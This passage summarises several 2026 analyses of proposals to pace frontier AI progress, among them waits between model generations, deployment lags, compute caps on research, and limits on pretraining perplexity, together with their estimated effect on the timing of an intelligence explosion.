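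Counting separate generations of models gives a different estimate. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that six more generations of Anthropic's Claude will follow once AI begins to improve itself rapidly. If each generation had to wait 14 days before work on the next could begin, the waits would add up to 84 days, more than twice Gould and Bostock's figure. But researchers can keep working on the next generation during a wait by using the previous model. Häggström regards the commitment as far too small in any case.

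A deployment lag and a cap on research compute also slow progress at different times. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) defines a lag as the minimum age, in months, of the models researchers can use. A lag has little effect while AI adds only a little to research, and more once AI does most of the work. A compute cap slows progress at once, because even human researchers need chips for their experiments.

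Limits on pretraining alone miss much of this research. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, discuss OpenAI's idea that developers could agree to limit how well their base models predict text. One difficulty, which they take from Pachocki's own proposal, is that such a limit doesn't account for advances outside pretraining. A developer could keep improving reinforcement learning, tools and the efficiency of its finished models, all of which would speed up its research.

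The effect is much larger when a policy also reduces experiments. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that limiting capabilities research to 15% of companies' compute, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year.
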